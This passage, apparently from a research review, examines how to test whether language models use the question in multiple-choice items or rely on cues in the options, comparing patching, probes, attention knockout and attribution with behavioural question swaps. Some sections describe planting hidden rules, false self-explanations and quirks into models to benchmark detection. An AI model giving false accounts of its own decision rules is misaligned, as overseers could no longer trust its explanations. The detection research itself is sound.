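The model may also work out the answer's *position* first and then fetch the letter there. To separate position from letter, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, patched part of the hidden state from one item's run into another's, using items that differ in both. Suppose the first item has the letters A, B, C and D, and its answer comes last. The second has E, Z, F and L, and its answer comes third. Copying the part that represents position from the second run into the first should change the first run's answer to C, the third letter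 of its own list. Copying the part that represents the letter should change it to F. The researchers used a method that learns which part to copy. On ARC's easier questions, in the best layer for each, the position patch gave the predicted letter 88% of the time in Gemma-2 2B and 84% in Llama-3.1 8B. The letter patch did so 94% and 99% of the time.

### Choosing a winner before the letter

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, looked for the model's choice earlier in the prompt. They propose that a model selects an option when it reaches the end of the list, then binds that option to its letter just before answering. They tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on 2,365 of ARC's easier questions and on 100 items that state their own answer, such as "This object is white. What color is this object?"

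Their main tool was the *linear probe*, a simple classifier that predicts a particular fact from a hidden state. One probe used the state at the line break after each option to predict whether that option was correct. The researchers trained it only on ARC, but from the middle layers onwards it also picked the right option in every color item.

A second probe predicted which of the four options the model would choose, using the hidden states after the whole list. At the line break after the last option, the probe was already accurate in the middle layers, although the model had not yet reached the word "Answer". At the tokens of the answer prompt, it did poorly until the late layers, where it did very well.

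The researchers then shuffled the letters but left the options in the same order, so a list might be labelled C, A, D, B. At the end of the list, the second probe could still detect the winning option's position but not its new letter. Close to the answer, the reverse was true. This is the best evidence for the two stages.

The evidence from patching is more mixed. Wong and colleagues patched from a "clean" run into a "corrupted" one, in which they had swapped either letters or option texts, and measured the effect as

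(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

where each term is the logit of the clean run's answer letter. A value of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the logit. When they copied only the part of the state that the second probe reads, the effect was close to 0 at the end of the list. It rose sharply at the last token before the answer. So a probe can read the winner at the end of the list, but editing what the probe reads there doesn't change the answer.

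Wong and colleagues suggest that the model converts this early information into a form that later controls the answer. The probe may also have picked up a by-product of a decision that the model stores elsewhere, perhaps at the individual options. Copying the complete hidden states at the line breaks after two options, matched by their text, gave values between 0.70 and 1.02. The states of the options therefore affect the answer, though the exact route is uncertain. Both models are small, and the researchers used only one prompt format.

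### Why finding the last step is not enough

Suppose one model picks the apple core because the question is about decay, and another picks it because the other three options are containers. The apple core is the fourth option, so both models must then output the letter D. The same attention heads in the same layers could do this in both models, so finding those heads doesn't show whether a model used the question.

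The studies mostly don't examine how the model chooses an answer. Lieberum and colleagues study only how the model finds the answer's letter and leave how it retrieves knowledge to future work. Mueller and colleagues test a hypothesis that takes the answer's position as given and doesn't specify how the model worked it out. Wiegreffe and colleagues patch between two prompts that have the same question and options, with the options in a different order. Whatever made the model prefer an answer is present in both runs, so the patch can show only how the model keeps track of where that answer is.

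They found that layer 24 of Olmo was the key layer both on HellaSwag and on a set of color items like "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" In the color items, the question states the answer and the distractors are random colors. In HellaSwag, the endings alone are often enough to identify the answer. Olmo may still have used the HellaSwag descriptions, but the location of the key layer doesn't show whether it did.

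A probe for correctness has a similar weakness. On ARC, it could be detecting how plausible an option looks by itself, which the model could judge without the question. The color items are more informative because a list of colors doesn't reveal which one the question mentions. The probe found the right color from the states at the options, so those states must have contained information from the question. As Wong and colleagues point out, that information may have been only that the color had already appeared in the prompt.

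### Question information in the option tokens

This also means that when the question comes first, the last token may get the question's content through the options, even if it attends strongly to them and barely to the question.

*Attention knockout*, which blocks attention between chosen tokens, can give the same misleading impression. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) applied it to models that answer questions about images. When the question asked the model to choose between listed options, the last token depended mainly on the options. Blocking its attention to the rest of the question reduced the probability of the correct answer only slightly. This is weak evidence that the models ignored the question, because the options come after the words that ask for the choice and can carry information from those words to the last token.

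Putting the options before the question blocks this route. In an informal experiment, one researcher compared the two orders in Llama 3 models. Llama 3.1-70B-Instruct scored 98.6% on ARC's easier questions with the question first and 91.8% with it last. When the task was only to say which option was a given word, Llama 3.2-3B got every item right in both orders. The researcher describes the difference as usually small, but it varied a lot. Moving the question to the end lowered Llama 3.1-8B's score on one task from 91.6% to 55.2%, and raised its instruction-trained version's score on one task from 41.8% to 74.8%.

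The researcher then took three combinations of model and task with at least 90% accuracy in both orders and listed the attention heads with the largest direct effects on the correct answer. The lists for the two orders were nearly identical, and the strongest heads ranked the same in both. When the options come first, no option can carry a mark identifying it as correct, because the model hasn't processed the question yet. The researcher therefore argues that these models can't rely mainly on such marks to answer, even when the question comes first.

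That conclusion is stronger than the evidence from the heads supports. The same heads could copy out the letter in both cases while information about the winner reached them by different routes. The researcher accepts much of this, noting that a list of heads with direct effects gives an incomplete picture, that a mark of correctness could act indirectly or through the same heads, and that the results cover only one family of models. Requiring 90% accuracy in both orders also excluded the cases where the order made the most difference, such as the model that lost 36 points. Marks on the options were most likely to matter in those cases.

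The accuracy figures alone still show that a model scoring 91.8% with the question last can combine the question with options it processed before reading it. Either order therefore leaves the model a way to use the question, and a test has to account for both.

### Copying a question from another item

The most direct test would patch the question's hidden states between two items with the same options but different gold answers. Such pairs are easy to make from the color items. One item is "Salmon meat is pink. What color is salmon meat?" with the options gray, black, white and pink, so the answer is D. Changing "pink" to "white" in the question changes the answer to C while the options stay the same.

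Mueller and colleagues provide nine variations of this item, but none does this. One replaces the salmon with a pink banana, which leaves the answer the same. Another changes "pink" to "yellow" in both the question and the options. For ARC, they vary only the order and the symbols. Pairs of ordinary test questions could come from a contrast set like the one Balepur and Rudinger built.

The test would have three steps:

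1. Run the model on the "white" prompt and save the hidden states of the question.
2. Run it on the "pink" prompt, and at one layer replace the question's hidden states with the saved ones.
3. Measure the lead of C over D, L = logit(C) − logit(D), and repeat for the other layers.

The share of the difference that the patch transfers is

(L patched − L pink) / (L white − L pink)

Suppose L is −4 for the "pink" prompt and +4 for the "white" one. If the patch raises L from −4 to +2, it has transferred 6 / 8 = 75% of the difference.

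If the two questions have the same number of tokens, patching all of the question before the first layer is the same as changing its words, so it shows nothing more than swapping the question and looking at the answer would. Patching becomes informative in later layers. As information moves from the question to the options, copying the question's states should have less effect and copying the options' states should have more. If patching the question does nothing in layer 20, its information may already have moved to other tokens. If the model relied only on the options, patching the question would have no effect at any layer, including the first.

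The formula is undefined for a model that relies entirely on the options, because the model's lead is the same for both prompts and the denominator is zero. An evaluator should check the denominator before calculating any share.

A common way of selecting items would also remove every case of the behavior that the test is meant to find. Wiegreffe and colleagues and Mueller and colleagues both patch only between prompts that the model answers correctly, which makes sense for studying how a model succeeds. But if two items have the same options and different gold answers, a model that ignores the question can't get both right, so this filter would exclude the pair.

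Even a patch in the right place can fail because the copied state doesn't fit its surroundings. In one comparison by Wong and colleagues, copying Llama's complete hidden states into options with different text restored only 0.18 of the effect, while copying just the part that the correctness probe uses restored 0.75. If a large patch has a small effect, it may therefore have disrupted the model's computation. Faster methods that approximate patching add further errors.

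The closest existing experiment concerns the passage in a reading test. Ok and Lee ran their models with the passage before the question and options, then copied the options' hidden states in the middle and late layers into a run with the passage at the end. Average accuracy rose by 6 points, which closed about 40% of the gap between the two orders. The options' states had therefore picked up usable information from the passage. These states could presumably pick up information from the question too, but the experiment doesn't test that because the question came before the options in both prompts.

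### Blocking attention to the question

Attention knockout approaches the problem from the other side. Before the model turns its attention scores into weights, the researcher sets the scores between chosen tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. *Map the Flow* (2025) measures the result as a percentage change in the probability of the model's original answer:

100 × (probability after blocking − probability before) / probability before

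If the probability of D fell from 0.95 to 0.76, the change would be −20%.

With the question first, its content can reach the last token directly or through the tokens in between, so the meaning of a result depends on which links the researcher blocks:

| Attention blocked | How the question can still reach the answer |
|---|---|
| From the last token to the question | Through the options and the words of the answer prompt |
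| From the options to the question | Directly, or through the words of the answer prompt |
| From all later tokens to the question | No route, if the block covers every layer |

If the first two blocks each have little effect but the third has a large one, the routes can probably substitute for each other. A small effect from blocking only a few layers is similarly inconclusive, because the information may pass through the other layers.

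In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) used only the first kind of block, on yes-or-no questions about images. When the question came after the image, blocking the last token's attention to the question in all 36 layers of Qwen3-VL-8B lowered accuracy by 5.6 points. When the question came before the image, the same block changed accuracy by only 0.4 points. They take this to mean that the answer draws on the question's tokens only when the question comes last. But they point out that the question's content can still reach the last token through the tokens in between, so the small effect doesn't show that the question had no influence on the answer.

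Only the third block, which closes every route from the question, could indicate that the model relies on the options. If the probabilities of all four letters stayed the same under this block, the question would not be affecting the answer. An unchanged answer alone is much weaker evidence, because the block is nearly the same as deleting the question, and the model might then guess the same answer from the options.

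A large drop in accuracy can also be misleading. When Ok and Lee put the passage first and blocked the options' attention to it, average accuracy fell from 69.3% to 42.5%. Accuracy was 12 points higher than that with the passage at the end, where the options can't draw on it either. On the science test SciQ, the scores were 60.9% with the block and 86.9% with the passage at the end. The block must therefore have lowered accuracy by more than the loss of information explains, probably because it put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. If a similar block on the question lowered accuracy, some of the drop could have the same cause.

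*Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) shows how to check for such damage. The researchers studied Laya, a small model that picks one of several options, each with a short name and a description. Laya is an encoder, so it doesn't generate text, and every token can draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones. The researchers moved each name to another option's description, so that a model relying on the names would choose wrongly. On 320 items altered this way, a version of Laya they had trained further followed the name 66.9% of the time.

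Laya scores each option at a special marker token. Khan and colleagues removed most of the shortcut by blocking attention from each marker to its option's name in layers 14 to 17 of 28. With this block, the model followed the misplaced name only 16.2% of the time. When the names were in their proper places, its accuracy barely changed, from 90.3% without the block to 90.0% with it.

With only the ordinary items, the block would have appeared to do nothing. Its effect showed up only because the researchers had also made items in which the shortcut and the description led to different answers. A test of question use likewise needs items in which the question conflicts with a clue in the options. The study also gives a reason not to rely on attention weights alone. The average weight across heads was a fairly good guide to which layers mattered (a correlation of 0.73), but the weights of individual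 heads were almost uncorrelated with which heads mattered (0.01). However, all of the study's items were synthetic, and a model that reads in both directions may route information differently from a language model.

### Comparing runs with and without the question

A third approach is to compare the model's hidden states at the same option in the full prompt and the choices-only prompt. If the states were identical, nothing from the question would have reached that option. But they will almost always differ, because deleting the question also shifts the positions of the later tokens and makes the prompt unusual.

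Abhinandan and colleagues made this kind of comparison with the hidden states of image patches. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two states point in the same direction. Compared with the image shown alone, the average similarity was 0.86 when the question came before the image and 0.91 when it came after. A question that comes after the image can't affect the patches, and the researchers attribute the difference between 0.91 and 1 to the general instructions at the start of the prompt. So most of the difference between 0.86 and 1 had nothing to do with the question. A comparison of options needs a similar control, such as a meaningless question of the same length.

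Even a real difference doesn't show that the model used the question, because its representations of the options might carry the question's topic without affecting the choice. To find out, the researcher would have to patch the difference into another run and see whether the answer changes.

Similar hidden states are just as ambiguous. A model may guess from the options that the apple core item is about decay, a strategy called question inference that Balepur and colleagues tested. Its hidden states may then resemble those from a run in which it read the word "decay" and used the question. Patching the last token's state from the choices-only run into the full run wouldn't show whether the full run used the question, because both runs answer D and the patched run probably would too.

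A third prompt that keeps the options but asks which object is most likely to shatter makes the comparison more useful. If the model relies only on the options, its state at the last token should be much the same for both questions. A model that uses the question should have states that diverge before the answer. The layer and token where they first diverge in a way that affects the chosen letter would show where the question begins to influence the answer. No published study seems to have made this three-way comparison on multiple-choice items.

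## Whether internal tests catch shortcuts that behavioral tests miss

An *internal test* uses a model's weights, gradients or hidden states, while a *behavioral test* uses only prompts and outputs. Tracing a question's influence through a model takes much more work than changing the question and reading the new answer. The extra work is worthwhile only if internal tests find shortcuts that behavioral tests miss, or raise fewer false alarms.

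To compare internal and behavioral tests, we need some models known to use a shortcut and some known not to. A test's *detection rate* is the share of the shortcut-using models that it flags, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of the other models that it flags. Suppose 50 models tend to pick the longest option and 50 don't. A test that flags 45 of the first group and 20 of the second has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 40%. Neither rate means much alone, because a test that flagged every model would have a detection rate of 100%.

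Nobody has a list of the shortcuts that a commercial model uses, so researchers plant their own by training a model on data in which an artificial cue predicts the answer. They then confirm that the model uses the cue with a behavioral test, adding it to new inputs and checking that the output follows it. An internal test can't outdo a behavioral test that varies the right cue in enough prompts, because relying on a cue means that the output depends on it. Internal tests could still do better when the tester doesn't know which cue to vary or has few suitable prompts.

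### What each kind of test does best

Internal tests can start from the original item with its question in place. Attribution can show which words of the apple core item raised the score of D. Because it works on one item at a time, it is useful when the options give away the answer to some items but not others. Patching can show where a cue enters the model. If one attention head carries the cue to the answer, a researcher can switch that head off and see how the model responds. Internal tests still need some altered inputs, since attribution requires a baseline and patching requires a second prompt.

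The best behavioral test is the question swap, which keeps the options and changes the question. If the model still picks the apple core when asked which object is most likely to shatter, the options probably determined its answer. The tester doesn't need the weights or a theory of how the model works. Nor does the tester need to know what the cue is, because any cue in the options is still there after the swap.

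### Cues planted in text

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, tested whether attribution methods rank a planted cue highest. They added artificial words that determined the label to three datasets, two of film reviews and one of comments labeled for toxicity. In the simplest version, a single word determined the label. In another, that word mattered only if a second word was also present, and in the last, the label depended on the order of two words.

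The researchers trained BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of network, on each dataset with each cue. On test items where only the cue revealed the label, these models scored at least 99.7%, while models trained without the cue scored 50%. The researchers could therefore be sure the models used the cue.

They then measured precision. If the cue had two words, for example, precision was the share of those words among the two with the most credit. The table gives the range over the nine combinations of dataset and cue:

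| Method | What it needs | Precision, BERT | Precision, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient (L2 norm) | Gradients | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| Gradient × input | Gradients | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |
| Integrated gradients, with masked or unknown words as the baseline | Gradients | 0.47–0.99 | 0.71–1.00 |
| LIME, with 3,000 altered inputs | Outputs only | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |

LIME hides random sets of words, records how the output changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results. It is a behavioral test by the definition above, yet on BERT it matched or beat gradient × input and integrated gradients in all nine cases. Gradient size did best on BERT but badly on most of the LSTM's two-word cues. So a method that works on one model may fail on another, and a tester with an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which method to trust.

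These figures aren't detection rates. The cue was always present and in use, so the experiment couldn't measure false alarms. High precision also helps only if someone looks at the top-ranked words and recognizes them as a shortcut. That is easy with artificial words but harder with "apple core", which is also the right answer.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used a more natural cue. They trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews, and inserted one actor's name into some positive reviews and another's into some negative ones. The cue appeared in about 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews. This was enough to lower accuracy a lot when a name appeared in the wrong kind of review:

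| Review | Original name | Misleading name |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 69.9% | 33.4% |

When the cue appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every review with a misleading name.

To find out how the name affected the answer, they patched chosen routes through the model, comparing each review with a copy that had a neutral name of the same length. The strongest effect came from a few attention heads in the last layers, which attended to the name and pushed the output towards one label. Patching this route alone reproduced 11.0 points of the 19.5-point drop in accuracy that the misleading name caused on positive reviews. Switching off the heads cut the average drop from about 30 points to 6 and barely changed accuracy on reviews with their original names. This is the best example here of what an internal test can add, because a behavioral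 test could have shown that the name mattered but not which heads to switch off.

They turned this finding into an attribution method, Head-based Token Attribution (HTA). It gives token *i* the score

HTA(*i*) = Σ *A*(*i*) × *D*(*i*)

where the sum covers the heads with large effects on the label. *A*(*i*) is the attention that a head pays to the token from the end of the prompt, and *D*(*i*) is how far the information there favors one label over the other.

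They compared HTA with LIME and integrated gradients on the same cue. Each of 1,000 positive reviews appeared once with the misleading name and once with a random one, and a good method should score the misleading name higher. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen misleading name gets a higher score than a randomly chosen neutral one. HTA, which uses the model's internals, and LIME, which uses only its outputs, did about equally well, and both beat integrated gradients. HTA left a wider gap between the two groups of scores, so it should be easier to set a threshold for it from a few examples. It also needed one run of the model per review, while LIME needed 3,000.

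The researchers knew to look at names. They also note that HTA can mislead when a model processes text properly, because information from a whole sentence may collect at its final period. This problem would be worse in a multiple-choice prompt because, when the question comes first, the hidden states at "apple core" can carry the result of comparing that option with the question. A head that reads those states might be picking up a cue or the correct answer, and HTA could give the same score in both cases.

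### Cues that the tester doesn't suspect

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) measured false alarms and tested what happens when the tester doesn't know the cue. It used images and, like the two studies above, didn't include a multiple-choice test.

Their models estimated bone age from hand X-rays, classified knee X-rays, or identified dog breeds. The planted cue was a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, and it always went with one class. They added the cue to images that the model had put in other classes. The model counted as using the cue if more than 85% of these images moved to the cue's class, and as normal if fewer than 10% did.

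The researchers then compared each attribution map with an ideal map that highlights only the cue. A similarity of 1 means that the maps are identical. For integrated gradients and images with the tag, the averages were:

| Images | Model that uses the tag | Normal model |
|---|---|---|
| Hands | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Knees | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Dogs | 0.79 | 0.77 |

On the dog images, the method highlighted the tag almost as much when the model didn't use it as when it did. Treating a highlighted tag as evidence of a shortcut would therefore produce many false alarms. Some of the highlighting may be accurate, since a tag can affect a model's scores without changing its answer, but it would still mislead a tester who wants to know whether the tag decides answers.

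A tester who doesn't suspect the tag may have only images without it. On such images, the integrated gradients maps of the two kinds of model had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by the researchers' rule of thumb. The maps therefore differed, but a tester with only one model has no normal model to compare it with. No map can point to the tag either, since it isn't in the image. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods can't reliably reveal an unknown cue.

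They also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model. Without explanations, the median rating of a model that used a cue was 4. With any of three kinds of explanation, it was 3, the middle of the scale. It fell to 2 only among participants who were warned about possible cues and given TCAV, a method that measures how much a user-chosen concept affects a class. But this group's median rating of the normal model was also only 3, compared with 4 for people who used TCAV without the warning, so some of the effect may have been general suspicion. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may reveal unknown cues.

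For language models, the closest comparison of internal and behavioral evidence is *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026). They trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, each to answer yes or no using a hidden rule. The rule used one to four of ten labeled facts, such as a car's color and horsepower. Another language model was then given ten inputs with the trained model's answers, sometimes with the output of one internal method, and had to predict the trained model's answers to new inputs.

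Some of the trained models had also learned to explain their rule truthfully. Asking these models for an explanation worked at least as well as any internal method. Gradient-based methods improved the predictions by 3 to 5 percentage points for models that gave no explanation or a false one. Several other popular internal methods gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues suggest that gradients track which facts affect the decision, whereas the other methods mostly reflect what the facts are. The same problem arises in multiple-choice tests when a model's hidden states represent the question but its answer doesn't depend on the question.

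They also derive an upper limit on how much an internal method can help:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(*I* / 2)

Here *I* is the information, in nats, that the method provides about the model's next answer beyond what the model's earlier answers and explanations provide. A gain of 5 points requires *I* to be at least 2 × 0.05² = 0.005. If the earlier answers already reveal the rule, *I* is zero and no internal method can help.

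*Pando* probably makes behavioral tests look weaker than they are, because it used ten random inputs. A tester who could change one fact at a time, as in a question swap, would learn more from each answer. However, the ranking of the methods was the same with 3 to 50 inputs.

Internal tests can sometimes reveal information that a model's output doesn't show. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a task in which an ant moves around a grid and the model judges a proposed final position. The wrong positions are the right answers to other items, so the position alone doesn't reveal whether it is correct, similar to a contrast set. On short paths, a probe of the hidden states scored 0.70, compared with 0.59 for the model's output, where 0.5 is chance. On long paths, neither did much better than chance. But when models wrote their own answers, a baseline that used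 ten features of the visible text did at least as well as the probes. A probe's success is therefore evidence of hidden information only if a similar test on the visible text fails. Even then, the probe shows what the model represents, but not which cue decides its answer.

### Errors in fast patching

Ordinary activation patching needs a separate run for each part of the model, so testing every attention head in Chinchilla 70B would take 5,120 runs for each pair of prompts. *Attribution patching* replaces them with an estimate from a single gradient calculation. It treats the output as a straight line:

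estimated effect = *g* · δ

where δ is the change in a head's activation and *g* is the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, studied how wrong this can be. Their correction adds the curvature of the output, *H*:

corrected effect = *g* · δ + ½ δᵀ*H*δ

Suppose a head's activation is a single number, with *g* = 0.1, *H* = 0.5 and δ = 2. Attribution patching estimates an effect of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The correction adds ½ × 0.5 × 2² = 1, so the corrected effect is 1.2, six times the first estimate. If this head carried an option cue to the answer, a researcher who looked only at the largest estimates could easily miss it.

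Zhang and Wang compared the estimates with ordinary patching on 14 combinations of model and task, none of them multiple-choice. The table shows the average error for the five most important components, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the "names" task, the model works out which person in a sentence received something, and in the "facts" task it recalls a fact:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Correction in five steps |
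|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

The correction worked well for names in two of these models but hardly helped with facts. In Pythia-410M, a single correction doubled the error because the curvature changed over such a large δ. According to the paper's text, a single correction removed 72–90% of the error for attention heads, but the reduction exceeds 62% in only one of the 14 combinations in its main table.

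They also propose a warning score, which divides the size of the curvature term by the size of the original estimate. In the example, the score is 1 / 0.2 = 5. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. But only 36% of the flagged estimates were that wrong, so a researcher would have to recheck many good ones. In GPT-2, the score correctly flagged a head that ranked 7th by ordinary patching but only 27th by attribution patching. The correction moved it up to 12th.

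Even a perfect correction would only reproduce ordinary patching, which can locate a computation without showing whether it is a shortcut. Mueller and colleagues' benchmark has a similar limit. It includes ARC and scores methods for finding a *circuit*, a part of the model that reproduces the whole model's behavior. If the model always picked the longest option, a method that found the circuit responsible would get a high score even if nobody noticed the shortcut.

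### Four difficult cases

If every available model tends to pick the longest option, comparing the models' rankings, as Balepur and Rudinger did with their contrast set, could miss this shortcut. Some internal methods could miss it too, because they compare a model's hidden states with those of a clean version, and no clean version would exist. A question swap doesn't have this problem because it tests each model separately.

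Attribution has more trouble with a cue that the tester doesn't know about. For example, the writers of a benchmark might phrase gold answers slightly more carefully than distractors. Attribution might then spread small credits over many ordinary words, which would look like normal reading. If a swapped question made a distractor correct, a model that relied on the careful phrasing would still tend to choose the old answer. The swap would show that the model relied on some cue but not which one, and attribution could then help to find it. Attribution can also come first, as when Mudrakarta and colleagues used it to choose which question words to change.

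Question inference, in which a model guesses the question from the options, can mislead both behavioral and internal tests. A choices-only test can wrongly flag it as a shortcut, a false alarm that *BenchMarker* tries to avoid by checking the guessed question. But a model could also guess the question and then ignore the real one. On the apple core item, it would answer correctly and its hidden states would represent decay, as they should, so a probe for the topic would not detect the problem. Swapping the question would reveal it, because the model would still pick the apple core.

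Outsiders can't run most internal tests on a closed model, but they can still swap questions and read the answers. They can also run LIME through a public interface, though it needs thousands of prompts and a graded measure of the output. Testing a downloadable model instead is a poor substitute, because models trained on different data may have learned different shortcuts.

These cases mostly favor question swaps, but an internal test might have the advantage in one of them. A model could process every question and choose the longest option only when it can't work out the answer. If the new questions are easier than the old ones, it will answer them properly and pass. If they are equally hard, it may repeat its old answer because it can't work out the new one, which is hard to distinguish from using a cue. Attribution or patching on the original hard item could in principle show the model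 using the option's length, but no study has tested whether they do.

### A direct comparison

No published study seems to have scored internal and behavioral tests on the same option cue in a multiple-choice test. The experiment would be feasible with small models:

1. Collect lists of four options, each with two questions that have different gold answers. Train a classifier on the options alone to confirm that it can't beat chance.
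2. Plant a cue by adding a few harmless words to one option in each list, which makes it the longest. In different versions of the training data, make the longest option correct in 25%, 40%, 70% or 100% of the items.
3. Train many copies of a model on each version. At 25% the cue is useless, so these copies serve as the normal models.
4. Measure each copy's true reliance on the cue with question swaps on option lists that it hasn't seen.
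5. Give the trained models to testers who don't know the cue, and compare the detection and false-alarm rates of their tests.

For step 4, the researchers would keep the cue on one option and ask the question for which another option is correct. They would then repeat the question without the cue:

reliance = P(picks the option, with the cue) − P(picks the option, without the cue)

If a model picks the wrong option 46% of the time with the cue and 6% without it, its reliance is 0.40. The subtraction removes mistakes the model would have made anyway. The researchers should measure the normal models the same way, because a model may already have preferred long options before this training.

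Using question swaps to establish the ground truth gives behavioral tests an unfair advantage. To reduce it, the testers should work with different items and a fixed number of model runs, and only the researchers should know where the cue is. Behavioral testers could then use choices-only prompts, choice sensitivity or their own question swaps, while internal testers could use attribution, patching or attention knockout. The researchers would set each test's threshold on a separate group of models so that it flags about 5% of normal ones, and then compare detection rates. With 60 cue-using models, a detection rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about 10 points, so detecting a small advantage would require more models. *Pando* used 720 models, which shows that a larger study is practical.

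The result could depend on how the researchers plant the cue. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave two small language models odd habits, such as mentioning submarines whenever the topic was military. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that the habit appeared about equally often. Internal methods still found the habit much more easily in some versions than in others. It was often harder to find when the researchers had mixed it into the model's original training instead of adding it afterwards, and generally much harder to find in models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers. A shortcut that a model picks up in ordinary training may be harder still to find, so an experiment that only added the cue at the end would probably overstate how well internal tests find shortcuts.

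Attribution should do best when the cue is a fixed phrase, like the artificial words that Bastings and colleagues inserted. It should do less well when the cue is an option's length relative to the others, because there is no single word to highlight. The experiment could include both cues, along with one that works only when a certain word appears in the question, which a choices-only prompt would miss. Reporting results separately for questions that the model can and can't answer without the options would also show whether internal tests detect a model that uses the cue only when it doesn't know the answer.
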